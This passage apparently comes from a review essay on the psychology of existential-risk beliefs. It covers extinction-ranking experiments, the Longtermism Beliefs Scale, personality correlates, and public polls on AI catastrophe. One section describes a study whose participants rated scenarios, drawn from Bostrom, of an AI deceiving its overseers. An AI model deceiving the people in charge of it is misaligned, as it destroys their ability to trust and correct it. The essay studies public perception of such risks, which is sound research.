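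- C: a catastrophe that immediately kills 100 percent

Most people rank A best and C worst. The researchers wanted to know whether people see a greater difference between A and B or between B and C.

With about 8 billion people alive, B would kill 6.4 billion and C another 1.6 billion. If only deaths count, the first difference is four times the second. But the survivors of B could rebuild and have descendants, while C would prevent all future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, conservatively in his view, that at least 10 quadrillion (10^16) people could live in the future. If those lives count fully, the second difference is more than a million times the first. Schubert and colleagues say that people who find the second difference greater consider extinction "uniquely bad".

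Parfit himself found the second difference greater but thought most people would disagree. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, treats that prediction as a psychological hypothesis, because it concerns what people think and not what is right. To test it, the team randomly assigned British and American adults to one of five versions of the question:

- The control version had only the three outcomes above.
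- In the zebra version, the catastrophe killed 80 or 100 percent of zebras instead of people.
- In the sterility version, nobody died, but 80 or 100 percent of people became unable to have children.
- The reminder version asked people to consider the long-term consequences.
- In the good-future version, humanity went on to live for a very long time without war, crime or depression unless everyone died.

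Oxford students and EAs who considered existential risk the most important cause answered only the first and last versions. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK adults | US adults | Oxford students | EAs focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
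| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out anyone who did not rank A best and C worst, about one in six Britons in the control version. With everyone included, the British shares would be 19 percent in the control version, 39 percent in the reminder version and 67 percent in the good-future version, so the exclusions don't explain the pattern.

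Parfit's prediction was right. The researchers attribute this to people's strong feelings for the victims, which make them focus on the immediate deaths. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, more people notice that only one outcome leaves a future. The sterility result is less certain because the increase among Americans over the control version, from 19 to 29 percent, fell just short of statistical significance.

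People may also choose the first difference because they doubt that humanity would recover from losing 80 percent of its members, which would make B nearly as bad as C in the long run, or because they think that people who never come into existence don't lose anything. Participants read nothing about recovery in the control version, but they read that it is possible in the reminder version and that it happens in the good-future version. Some of the increase may therefore come from new information about B rather than from greater concern for the future.

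### A four-sentence reminder

In the four-sentence reminder, people read that they should remember the long-term consequences, that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed many people, and that extinction would leave no future. Assuming nobody moved in the opposite direction, the reminder changed the answers of about a third of the Britons and a quarter of the Americans who would otherwise have found the first difference greater.

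A fixed trait cannot explain that change, since random assignment made the groups alike on average. Long-horizon thinking must be partly a temporary state that depends on what people have just read. A short text could therefore produce much of the difference that the organiser with two groups to fill might hope to get by selecting certain people. But the participants answered right after reading the reminder, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Some may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. And half of the Britons still found the first difference greater, so lasting differences between people may also matter.

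Other experiments suggest that concern for the future is easy to shift. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2025) found that teaching people about longtermism increased their concern for future generations and their action to protect them. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested appeals on behalf of future generations in three experiments. According to Syropoulos (2025), in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, brief and inexpensive exercises of this kind can widen people's moral concern.

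Among the EAs who put existential risk first, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. Schubert and colleagues think this judgment may be a key motive for working to prevent extinction. That is plausible, but the figure comes from only 28 people, and the true share could be anywhere from about 69 to 94 percent. The team recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where arguments like Parfit's are common, so they may already have seen the equivalent of the reminder many times. The share was fairly close, at 77 percent, among British adults who read about a good future, although most of them had presumably never considered the question before.

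### Cognitive reflection and optimism

The experiments tested only one reasoning trait, performance on the bat-and-ball problem and similar puzzles. People who did better were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, in both the British and the American sample. For the British sample, the paper reports a coefficient of 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.6 for each additional correct answer, but a coefficient of 0.15 implies an odds ratio of about 1.16. The 1.6 is probably a misprint, since the American coefficient and odds ratio, 0.21 and 1.2, are consistent with each other.

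Assuming it is, the effect is small. If 25 percent of people with no correct answers found extinction uniquely bad, the share among people with three correct answers would be about 34 percent in Britain and 38 percent in the United States. The reminder had a larger effect, roughly tripling the odds in both countries.

Cognitive reflection also can't explain much of the difference between EAs and the public. In the comparison with kidney donors, EAs scored about half a standard deviation above the controls, or roughly half a problem more on a three-problem test. That difference alone would raise the British share from 23 percent to about 25 percent.

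Schubert and colleagues suggest that deliberation may lead people to find extinction uniquely bad, while intuition leads them not to. The correlation with puzzle-solving fits that idea, but people who solve more puzzles may also have more schooling or be more used to thought experiments. The Oxford students' answers in the control version seem to add only limited support. The 37 percent who found extinction uniquely bad is a share that excludes about a third of the students, who didn't give the expected ranking. With everyone included, the share was 24 percent, compared with 19 percent of British adults.

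An earlier survey of 183 Americans, in the same paper, found a stronger link with optimism. Respondents were asked how bad extinction would be, without comparing it to anything else. People who described themselves as more optimistic considered it worse (*r* = 0.32), as did people who thought the future would be better than the present (*r* = 0.51). This makes sense, because extinction destroys more value if the future would have been good. But optimists may also expect humanity to avoid disaster. If so, recruiting optimists would give the organiser a group that considers extinction unusually bad but also unusually unlikely.

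### The Longtermism Beliefs Scale

The second method is a questionnaire, which Syropoulos, Law and colleagues developed in *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* to measure how far people keep future generations in mind, feel responsible for them and think we can affect their lives. The team took 20 statements from popular books on longtermism, dropped three, and added 11 written by ChatGPT. They then kept the seven most closely related to the rest. These include the statements that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority and that there are things we can do to steer the future in a better direction.

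In the first two surveys, nearly everyone agreed with the statements. The average rating across the seven statements was almost 6 out of 7 in the second survey, which left little room to distinguish strong concern from mild goodwill. Most people had been picturing a future about 100 years away, so the team began to specify how far into the future people should think.

Unexpectedly, when people rated one time frame at a time, their first ratings were about equally high for 100 years from now and 10,000 years from now. People lowered their ratings for the distant future mainly when they had already rated a nearer time. As with the reminder about extinction, the answers depended on what people had just been thinking about.

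The final version shows all the time frames together. People rate each of the seven statements on four sliders, one each for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now, with scales from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). In the largest survey, of about 1,500 Americans, the averages were 79, 66, 58 and 52, respectively.

To count as a longtermist, a person has to score high for the nearest time frame and stay high for the more distant ones. The team first defined "high" as above the sample's average for 1,000 years, which was about 79, and later as at least 75. Some passages in the papers imply that scores must not fall at all for more distant time frames, while others require only that they stay above the threshold. Someone whose scores fall from 100 to 85 would count only under the second description. In each of two surveys, 23 percent of people met the rule, which is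 the source of the claim that about a quarter of Americans are longtermists.

That share depends heavily on the method. After reading a short description of longtermism, 63 percent of the 1,500 said they were longtermists. This included 87 percent of those who met the rule but also more than half of those who didn't. In a later survey of 973 people, the researchers used five definitions:

| Definition of a longtermist | Share |
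|---|---|
| Gives any part of a $10 bonus to a long-term charity | 56% |
| Calls themselves one after reading a description | 45% |
| Meets the rule on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale | 24% |
| Has at least moderate moral concern for people at all four distances | 15% |
| Values money for future people highly, however distant they are | 11% |
| Meets all five definitions | 2.5% |

Of the 973 people, 25 met all five definitions, whereas only about one would have if the definitions were unrelated. The definitions are therefore related, but most people who meet one fail at least one other.

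The scale's main weakness is that people can agree with its statements without accepting any sacrifice. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, acknowledge that fewer people might score high if the statements made the trade-off with the present explicit. *Focused on the Future or Preoccupied by the Present?* found, in a representative sample of 1,100 Americans, that people with more concern for future generations also included them more in their moral circle, but the link was much weaker when concern for the future had to come at the expense of the present. Effective altruists who fund AI safety instead of malaria nets accept this kind of trade-off, so a high score is a poor guide to whether someone would join them.

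In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, people who met the criterion also gave more moral weight to present-day outgroups and to nature than other people did. This is good for longtermism's reputation, but it may also mean that the scale partly measures a general readiness to express concern for anyone.

### Caring about the future and feeling able to change it

The scale also mixes concern for future people with the belief that we can affect their lives. A woman might care as much about people a million years from now as about her neighbours, but doubt that anything we do today will still matter to them. She should give a low rating to the statement about steering the future, and that rating alone could put her below the threshold. A falling score can therefore reflect doubt about our influence rather than declining concern. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) raise a similar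 point about people's preference for helping in the present, since the future is uncertain as well as distant.

In a factor analysis, the seven statements formed a single factor instead of separating the two attitudes, probably because people who care about the future usually also say that it can be improved. *Caring for present and future generations alike* describes the scale as mainly about practical influence on the future rather than the moral worth of future people, but later papers use it to measure "intergenerational concern".

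An earlier project by Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) comes closer to separating them. It measured people's sense of responsibility for future generations, their identification with them and their perceived ability to affect them as separate outcomes. All three were higher among people who think more about the consequences of their actions or feel closer to their own future selves. These results don't show which outcome matters most for work on existential risk. The difference is important in principle because someone who cares a great deal but feels powerless may think extinction would be terrible and is likely, yet still choose another cause.

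### The personality of longtermists

*Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) compared longtermists with other Americans in six studies with 4,787 participants in total. Most of those who counted as longtermists on the scale had probably never heard of the movement. The table shows how far longtermists scored above other people on broad personality traits, in standard deviations (*d*). Differences smaller than about 0.16 are hard to distinguish from chance.

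| Trait | Big Five survey (691 people) | HEXACO survey (776) | Final survey (973) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotionality, or emotionality | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Honesty-humility | – | 0.25 | 0.35 |

HEXACO is a model with six traits instead of five. The sixth, honesty-humility, is a tendency to be sincere, fair and modest. The final survey used a short HEXACO questionnaire.

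The largest difference was in agreeableness, and it comes from the Big Five survey, the only one of the six studies that the team did not preregister. Even this difference would be only modestly useful for recruiting longtermists. If scores follow a bell curve, about 35 percent of people one standard deviation above average in agreeableness would be longtermists, compared with 27 percent of the whole sample.

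By the final survey, the difference in agreeableness had shrunk to 0.11. That survey measured the trait with only four statements, which had a reliability of 0.42. Reliability that low would reduce a true difference of 0.44 to about 0.30. A change in how agreeableness was defined probably explains much of the remaining drop. HEXACO agreeableness is mostly about patience and forgiveness, while the Big Five version gives more weight to compassion. The findings on open-mindedness and conscientiousness are safer because those differences were similar in all three surveys.

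Longtermists were no higher than others in negative emotionality, also called neuroticism. They did score higher in emotionality in the HEXACO survey, but that trait also includes sentimental attachment to other people, and the difference disappeared in the final survey. *The Motivation to Protect Future Generations as a Source of Meaning*, which reports seven studies with 3,316 participants, likewise found that people with more concern for future generations were no less anxious or depressed than others, although they saw more meaning in their lives. Anxious people therefore don't seem especially likely to care about the far future, though this doesn't show whether they are more afraid of AI.

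Longtermists scored lower on sadism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), by about 0.2 standard deviations in one survey and up to 0.5 in another, but they were no less narcissistic. In the final survey, people who called themselves longtermists after reading the description were more narcissistic than those who didn't (0.34), and so were people who donated to the long-term charity (0.28). The researchers suspect that some of them wanted to look good. A movement that recruits people by asking whether they identify with its ideas might therefore attract a somewhat different group from the people who score high on the scale.

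Another survey measured 783 people's beliefs about the world in general. Longtermists more often saw it as meaningful (0.41), interconnected (0.36) and worth exploring (0.35), and they were less willing to accept it as it is (−0.25). The researchers had also predicted that longtermists would see the world as less safe, but they hardly differed from the other respondents (0.10). This is mild evidence that concern for future generations doesn't come from a general sense of danger.

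Longtermists score better than other people on almost every trait in these surveys, which is a reason for caution. Respondents who want to make a good impression will say that they care about future generations and deny that they enjoy hurting people. A habit of agreeing with statements may also raise scores on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, because the team dropped all the statements that a longtermist would disagree with. That habit can't explain longtermists' lower scores on unpleasant traits, but the wish to make a good impression could. When the researchers defined longtermists by their donations instead of their opinions, the differences in honesty-humility and sadism nearly vanished, although donors were still more agreeable (0.27).

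The findings also don't carry over easily to effective altruists. In the 2018 EA Survey, members who leaned towards long-term causes were slightly lower in perspective taking, and alignment researchers in 2024 were less agreeable than other EAs. Both sets of results can hold because members had to rank long-term causes above poverty and mental health to score highly in the EA Survey, while the public could approve of everything at once. Agreeable people may readily say that future generations matter but be reluctant to put them ahead of people who need help now.

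Syropoulos and colleagues warn that attitudes to the future may be less stable than personality. If a short lesson can change who counts as a longtermist, a correlation between longtermism and agreeableness in one survey may not hold when the same people are surveyed again after the lesson.

### Abstract thinking and attention to consequences

Thinking about people in the year 12,000 requires some abstraction, so abstract thinkers might be more concerned about extinction. One version of this idea comes from construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in concrete detail. "Distant" can mean far away in time or space, socially remote, or unlikely. For example, people think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before it they think about shoes and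 taxis.

People also differ in how abstractly they usually think. In a common questionnaire, they choose between two descriptions of the same action. For example, making a list can be described as "getting organized" (abstract) or "writing things down" (concrete).

A tendency to think abstractly could make extinction seem both worse and less probable. Someone who thinks of a catastrophe as "the end of humanity" may notice the lost future, while someone who imagines individual deaths may focus on the victims. The higher shares in the zebra and sterility versions fit this loosely, since both versions make the human victims less vivid. But because unlikely events count as distant in the theory, abstract thinkers might also see extinction as more remote and therefore less probable.

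Neither the extinction experiments nor the surveys with the Longtermism Beliefs Scale measured how abstractly people think, so both suggestions are untested in these studies and abstract thinking remains only a theoretical predictor of concern about existential risk. Schubert and colleagues mention research in which psychological distance helps to explain why people don't act on climate change. That would make distance an obstacle to action, even if abstract thought helps people to see what is at stake.

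Researchers know more about two traits that concern a person's own future. Consideration of future consequences is how much people weigh the later effects of their present actions, measured with a standard 12-statement questionnaire. Future self-continuity is how closely people identify with their future selves, which they show by choosing among pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. In two surveys, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale correlated with consideration of future consequences at 0.23 and 0.32, but with future self-continuity at only 0.10 and 0.13.

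The correlations with expansive altruism (0.39 in both surveys) and impartial beneficence (0.31 in both) were as strong or stronger. Instrumental harm was unrelated to the scale (0.01). Caring about distant generations thus seems to be more related to caring about strangers than to planning for one's own old age. Wanting to be remembered and to leave a legacy correlated about as strongly as altruism did (0.36 and 0.37), so the motive isn't always selfless.

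Neither of these surveys included questions about extinction. Syropoulos and colleagues asked for the probability of extinction in another survey, but it didn't measure consideration of future consequences. The evidence linking this trait to existential risk is therefore indirect. People who weigh future consequences score higher on the scale, and people who score higher on the scale consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.43). Two correlations of this size don't guarantee that people who weigh future consequences also consider extinction worse.

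### Probability estimates and AI

The extinction experiments didn't measure how likely people thought a catastrophe was or specify its cause, so they provide no evidence about AI. Later surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, measured judgments of badness, probability and priority separately. About two-thirds of Americans considered extinction within the next 100 years bad, while most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. The median estimate of its probability was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, but the difference was not statistically significant.

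Most of these people did not think such a probability was high enough to make preventing extinction the top priority. The median American said it would have to be 30 percent, six times the median estimate. In another American survey, people ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight social issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Two experiments tested ways to change these priorities. In the first, half of the 1,000 American participants began by considering a risk to a city of one million people, which was meant to make the scale of human extinction more obvious. This lowered the median probability they required from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when they compared extinction directly with other issues, they gave it no more priority than the control group did.

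In the second experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences. One practice example was an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the control group, but the two groups gave extinction almost exactly the same priority. The examples about unlikely risks may have led people to think of small numbers, so the result doesn't prove that careful thinking lowers estimates, but it does show that a group's probability estimates can change by more than half while its priorities stay the same.

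Coleman and colleagues mentioned AI only as one example of a possible cause, and they reported no links with personality. The most direct evidence on such links comes from the second survey used to develop the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. Its 402 participants estimated the probability of extinction within 100 years at 18 percent on average, and people who scored higher on the scale gave slightly lower estimates (*r* = −0.09). With the longer, 28-statement version, the correlation was −0.12.

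The estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so a correlation of −0.09 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale would put the probability about 2 points lower. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from 5 points lower to almost nothing. So many people scored high in this survey that the true link may be somewhat stronger, but a sizeable positive link is unlikely. People with higher scores may give slightly lower estimates because they believe humanity can solve its problems. In another survey, people who scored higher on the scale were more confident that laws or technology could deal with extinction threats.

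The results for AI are mixed. In the first survey, people with higher scores were slightly more concerned about AI (0.14). In the second, they placed AI lower when ranking six threats by personal concern (−0.20). In the third, which had 903 participants, concern about AI was unrelated to scores. The paper's closing discussion nevertheless lists AI among the threats that high scorers worry about more.

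The negative result may be partly due to the ranking method. High scorers ranked climate change higher (0.30), and when one threat moves up, others move down. The scale may also favour climate change, because its statement about reducing existential risks mentions sustainable development goals. Conservatives scored somewhat lower on the scale in every survey (−0.11 to −0.34), so scores may partly reflect a political outlook that puts environmental problems first.

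The team collected these answers not long after ChatGPT appeared. In the second survey, people on average ranked AI fifth of the six threats, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids, and ahead of supervolcanoes. Probably few of them had thought much about how AI could cause extinction, so the correlations could be different now that the subject is more familiar.

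## Who in the general public expects an AI catastrophe

Concern for future generations hardly predicted how likely people thought extinction was. Other researchers have started with people who fear AI or expect the world to end and looked for other traits they share. Most of these studies measured feelings about AI, and few asked people how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### Personality and worry about AI

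People who discuss AI risk often call an estimate of the chance of catastrophe a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, used the term for a survey of 402 Americans, but they asked participants to rate their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" instead of asking for probabilities.

The survey ran on Prolific in June 2023. Some randomly chosen participants first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that a majority disagreed with the statements about AI doom, and that people agreed somewhat more with the positive statements about AI.

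People higher in neuroticism or loneliness viewed AI's large-scale effects less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more comfortable with new technology viewed them more favourably. Personality was measured with the short questionnaire from the 2018 EA Survey, so the true links with neuroticism and agreeableness may be stronger than the observed ones. People who earn money from online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than the average American, so the sample may be more optimistic about AI than the general public.

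A more serious problem is that lonely or anxious people may rate many things negatively, including AI. In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible worries about AI, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially everything). All the worries correlated positively with one another, at 0.48 on average, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variance. Someone who worries about superintelligence therefore tends to worry about AI scams and plagiarism too. A trait associated with general unease about AI will predict agreement with doom statements even if it is unrelated to expecting extinction.

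In the same survey, age, gender, education, politics, income, religiosity and several similar characteristics together explained only 8 percent of the variance in overall concern. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned. Self-rated knowledge of AI made no difference (−0.06), although only ten participants claimed to be experts. Comfort with technology did matter in the 2023 survey, but it may reflect liking gadgets more than understanding them.

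Studies that ask whether people see AI as good or bad have found similar results. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that agreeable people would view AI more positively and neurotic people more negatively. A later review of their results says that agreeableness and youth predicted positive attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories predicted negative ones, but it doesn't mention neuroticism. In *Conditional Values* (2026), which covers 24 countries, general optimism about science and technology best predicted whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity.

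### Fear of superintelligence and discomfort with ambiguity

*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reviews Stein's results and measures fear of the singularity separately from attitude to AI. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. The 159 American participants were mildly afraid of it (3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5), but had a mildly positive attitude to AI (4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7). Fear and attitude correlated at only −0.30, so plenty of people like AI and are still nervous about its future.

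Women were more afraid of the singularity than men. Fear was unrelated to education (−0.04), and its correlations with religiosity (0.15) and political orientation (0.11) were too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The survey didn't include the need for cognition scale, although two of its authors had earlier made a shorter version of it.

Another survey, of about 554 people, comes closer to testing a thinking style. It measured three attitudes to ambiguity: discomfort with it, absolutism (seeing things in black and white), and a need for complexity and novelty. It measured fear of AI by combining responses to three statements: that the respondent fears AI, that AI will destroy humankind, and that AI will cause many job losses. Only the second is about a catastrophe, and respondents reported their agreement with it, not how likely they thought it was.

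People who disliked ambiguity were more afraid of AI, with a coefficient of about 0.2 when the other two attitudes were held constant. The coefficient for absolutism was higher, about 0.3, but absolutists were also more *accepting* of AI, by about as much. This is odd because people who fear AI more generally accept it less. Absolutists may give stronger answers to everything, or some people may agree with whatever statement they see. Discomfort with ambiguity predicted only fear, so it is the more believable predictor.

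The need for complexity and novelty, which resembles need for cognition, had no relation to fear (0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.1). People who like complicated problems were slightly more accepting of AI. If enjoying thinking leads people to expect a catastrophe, fear is apparently not the reason.

### Dark traits and deceptive machines

In one study, 325 people read scenarios, based on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, in which an AI becomes intelligent enough to deceive the people in charge of it. They rated how plausible each scenario was and estimated its probability, but were not asked for the probability of extinction. They also answered questions about the risks of present-day AI and completed measures of the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

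Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how risky people found present-day AI, even after the researchers controlled for the Big Five. For the deception scenarios, the dark traits mattered among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, but a link within one part of a sample of 325 could easily be due to chance. If it is real, one possible reason is that a person who often manipulates others may find it easy to picture a machine doing so.

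Whether psychopathy raises or lowers people's estimates, it would also make little difference to effective altruists' average estimate, because their psychopathy scores were close to the public's.

### People who expect the end of the world

Many people expected an apocalypse long before anyone worried about AI. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, then surveyed 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom said the world would end within their lifetime.

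That is far more than surveys on human extinction suggest. The median American in the studies by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and they cite an earlier study in which only 3.1 percent of participants expected extinction within 100 years. The results probably differ because people mean different things by "the end of the world." Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or its transformation into a utopia. For example, a Christian who expects Jesus to return soon can believe the world is about to end without expecting humanity to die out.

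The sample was also chosen for religious diversity, with Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so it doesn't represent the population. Still, StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that in national polls, between 29 and 39 percent of Americans think they are living in the end times.

The questionnaire has 25 items covering five dimensions. Participants completed it, then each read about one of five kinds of global risk, randomly assigned, and rated how severe it was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. These actions included spending a tenth of US economic output on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. The table shows the main links.

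| Belief about the end of the world | View of the global risk | Support for extreme action |
|---|---|---|
| It is close | More severe | Higher |
| Humans will cause it | More severe | Higher |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | – | Lower |
| I have some control over it | More tolerable | Higher |
| It will turn out to be good | More tolerable | Higher |

The last row puzzled the researchers, because someone who welcomes the apocalypse has little reason to support martial law to prevent it. They found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained the result. These people may see fighting the danger as part of the story of the apocalypse, which ends well for those who take part.

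Beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15 percent of the variance in how severe people thought the risk was. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the links held after the team controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, so an anxious temperament doesn't fully explain why some people expect disaster. The direction of cause is unclear, though, because someone already alarmed about climate change or AI may therefore conclude that the end is near.

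The study provides less evidence about AI than the press coverage might suggest. Only about 280 people, a fifth of the sample, would have answered questions about technological risks, and that category combined AI with disinformation, so the answers can't distinguish a participant who thought fake news was a severe problem from one who expected AI to kill everyone. The severity rating is closer to a measure of how bad or frightening people find a risk than of how likely they think it is, and support for extreme action measures how much priority they give it. The study's only measure of expectation, how soon people think the world will end, isn't specific to AI.

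Answers varied greatly by religion. Muslims scored highest on average across the five dimensions, and evangelicals scored highest among the Christian groups on closeness and divine causation. Nonreligious people saw the end as less imminent than religious people did, but were about as likely to think humans could bring it about. In most groups the beliefs were stronger among the young, though UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* names evangelicals and Muslims as the exceptions. A mostly secular movement such as effective altruism would therefore find young people more inclined to expect the end, but would miss many of the religious people who expect it most strongly.

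### Polls on extinction from AI

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction. It estimated that 9 percent of US adults thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. A YouGov poll from the same month set no time limit and found that 17 percent thought it very likely and another 27 percent somewhat likely. Respondents judged likelihood in words, so "moderately likely" could mean 10 percent to one person and 50 percent to another.

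No national poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the question, so it is hard to say how expectations have changed as AI has become more capable. The newer figures mostly measure concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share is steady. In the team's own June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. When the team tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about extinction worked worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children worked best. SciTechDaily describes University of Zurich experiments with over 10,000 participants, who also took AI's present harms more seriously than the existential ones.

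The 2023 poll is still useful for comparing worry with perceived likelihood, because it asked about them separately. Worry about AI was more strongly linked to expecting net harm than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than everyone dying.

Women in that poll were more likely than men to support a pause in AI research and less likely to expect AI to do good. But they were less likely to think that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, which is a premise of most arguments for an AI catastrophe. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, but belief that AI would cause extinction declined with age. A researcher who used only fear or support for a pause to measure how likely people think a catastrophe is would have misidentified who expects one.

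### An audience that already expected a catastrophe

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked for a numerical probability. In March 2026 Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

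Before and after the event, participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose by 6 points, from about 51 to 57 percent. The median answer moved from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, which makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (61 percent) didn't change their answer, and some of those who did may have felt that a higher number was expected of them after the talk.

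The estimates from before the event are more relevant here. People who had read a great deal about AI risk did not arrive with significantly higher estimates than people who had read little. A moderate difference could go undetected in a sample of 89, but the result suggests that the audience's initial estimates were high less because of reading than because of whatever drew people to a talk with that title. This could be a personality trait, or they may have already believed the title. Kestin and Soares didn't measure any traits, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

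Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The undergraduates are highly educated and presumably enjoy thinking more than most people do, so those traits alone do not explain the audience's higher rate of agreement.

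### Thinking styles and probability estimates

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction relate to their need for cognition, cognitive reflection, utilitarian judgment or longtermism. The most informative survey would measure all four traits and ask the same people for that estimate. The closest existing result is the older one for the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which concerned extinction from any cause.

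*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) asked 1,850 people four questions about need for cognition and also whether they agreed that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats. The average answer to the question about threats was 4.9 out of 7, so people leaned towards agreement. But the study was about the use of AI in political discussions, and it treated the two measures as separate predictors of people's views on that use. Even a correlation between them would not show whether people with a higher need for cognition are more likely to expect a catastrophe, because the survey asked only whether AI "could pose" a threat. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can both agree completely.

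A better survey would not be hard to run. It would ask for a numerical estimate of the risk over a set period, say by 2100, and include people who had never heard of effective altruism. It would need about 800 people to detect a correlation of 0.1 with reasonable confidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the public's estimates vary widely, and in the US surveys by Coleman and colleagues the average estimate of extinction from any cause was 15 to 20 percent, three or four times the median. A few answers of "90 percent" can produce a correlation or hide one, so the researchers should report results for the median too.

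### The fearful and the effective altruists

People who fear or dislike AI are quite different from people who join effective altruism. The table compares the two groups on the characteristics for which there is evidence about people who fear AI.

| Characteristic | People more afraid of AI or more negative about it | Effective altruists compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Higher | Lower among men in 2018 |
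| Enjoyment of complex thinking | No difference | Higher |
| Agreeableness | Lower | Unclear |
| Gender | More often women | Mostly men |
| Education | No clear difference | Higher |

If fear were the main reason people expect an AI catastrophe, effective altruists should be less alarmed than the public, given their temperament. An anxious temperament would therefore be a poor explanation for any high estimates they give. It would also be a poor explanation for high estimates among longtermists in the general public, who were no more neurotic than other people.

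Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a different kind of selection. They argue that most people avoid reminders of death, and that members of the AI safety community are unusually able to think about human extinction and still work effectively. If so, the movement would attract people who stay calm when they hear about a catastrophe, and anxious people would stop listening. This fits the low neuroticism of respondents to the 2018 EA Survey, but nobody has tested the idea.

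The public's fears are limited evidence about people who have studied the subject. Most respondents in these surveys were reacting to a short statement, and temperament strongly influences quick reactions. The estimate of someone who has spent a year reading about AI might depend more on how convincing they find long chains of reasoning, which none of the fear scales measure.

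## Forecasters and AI experts who saw the same arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and assess predictions, has twice brought together people willing to argue about existential risk for weeks or months. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe converged much less than we would expect if evidence alone determined them.

The economist Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this idea. Perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with identical beliefs, know one another's current probabilities, and trust one another's rationality. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful.

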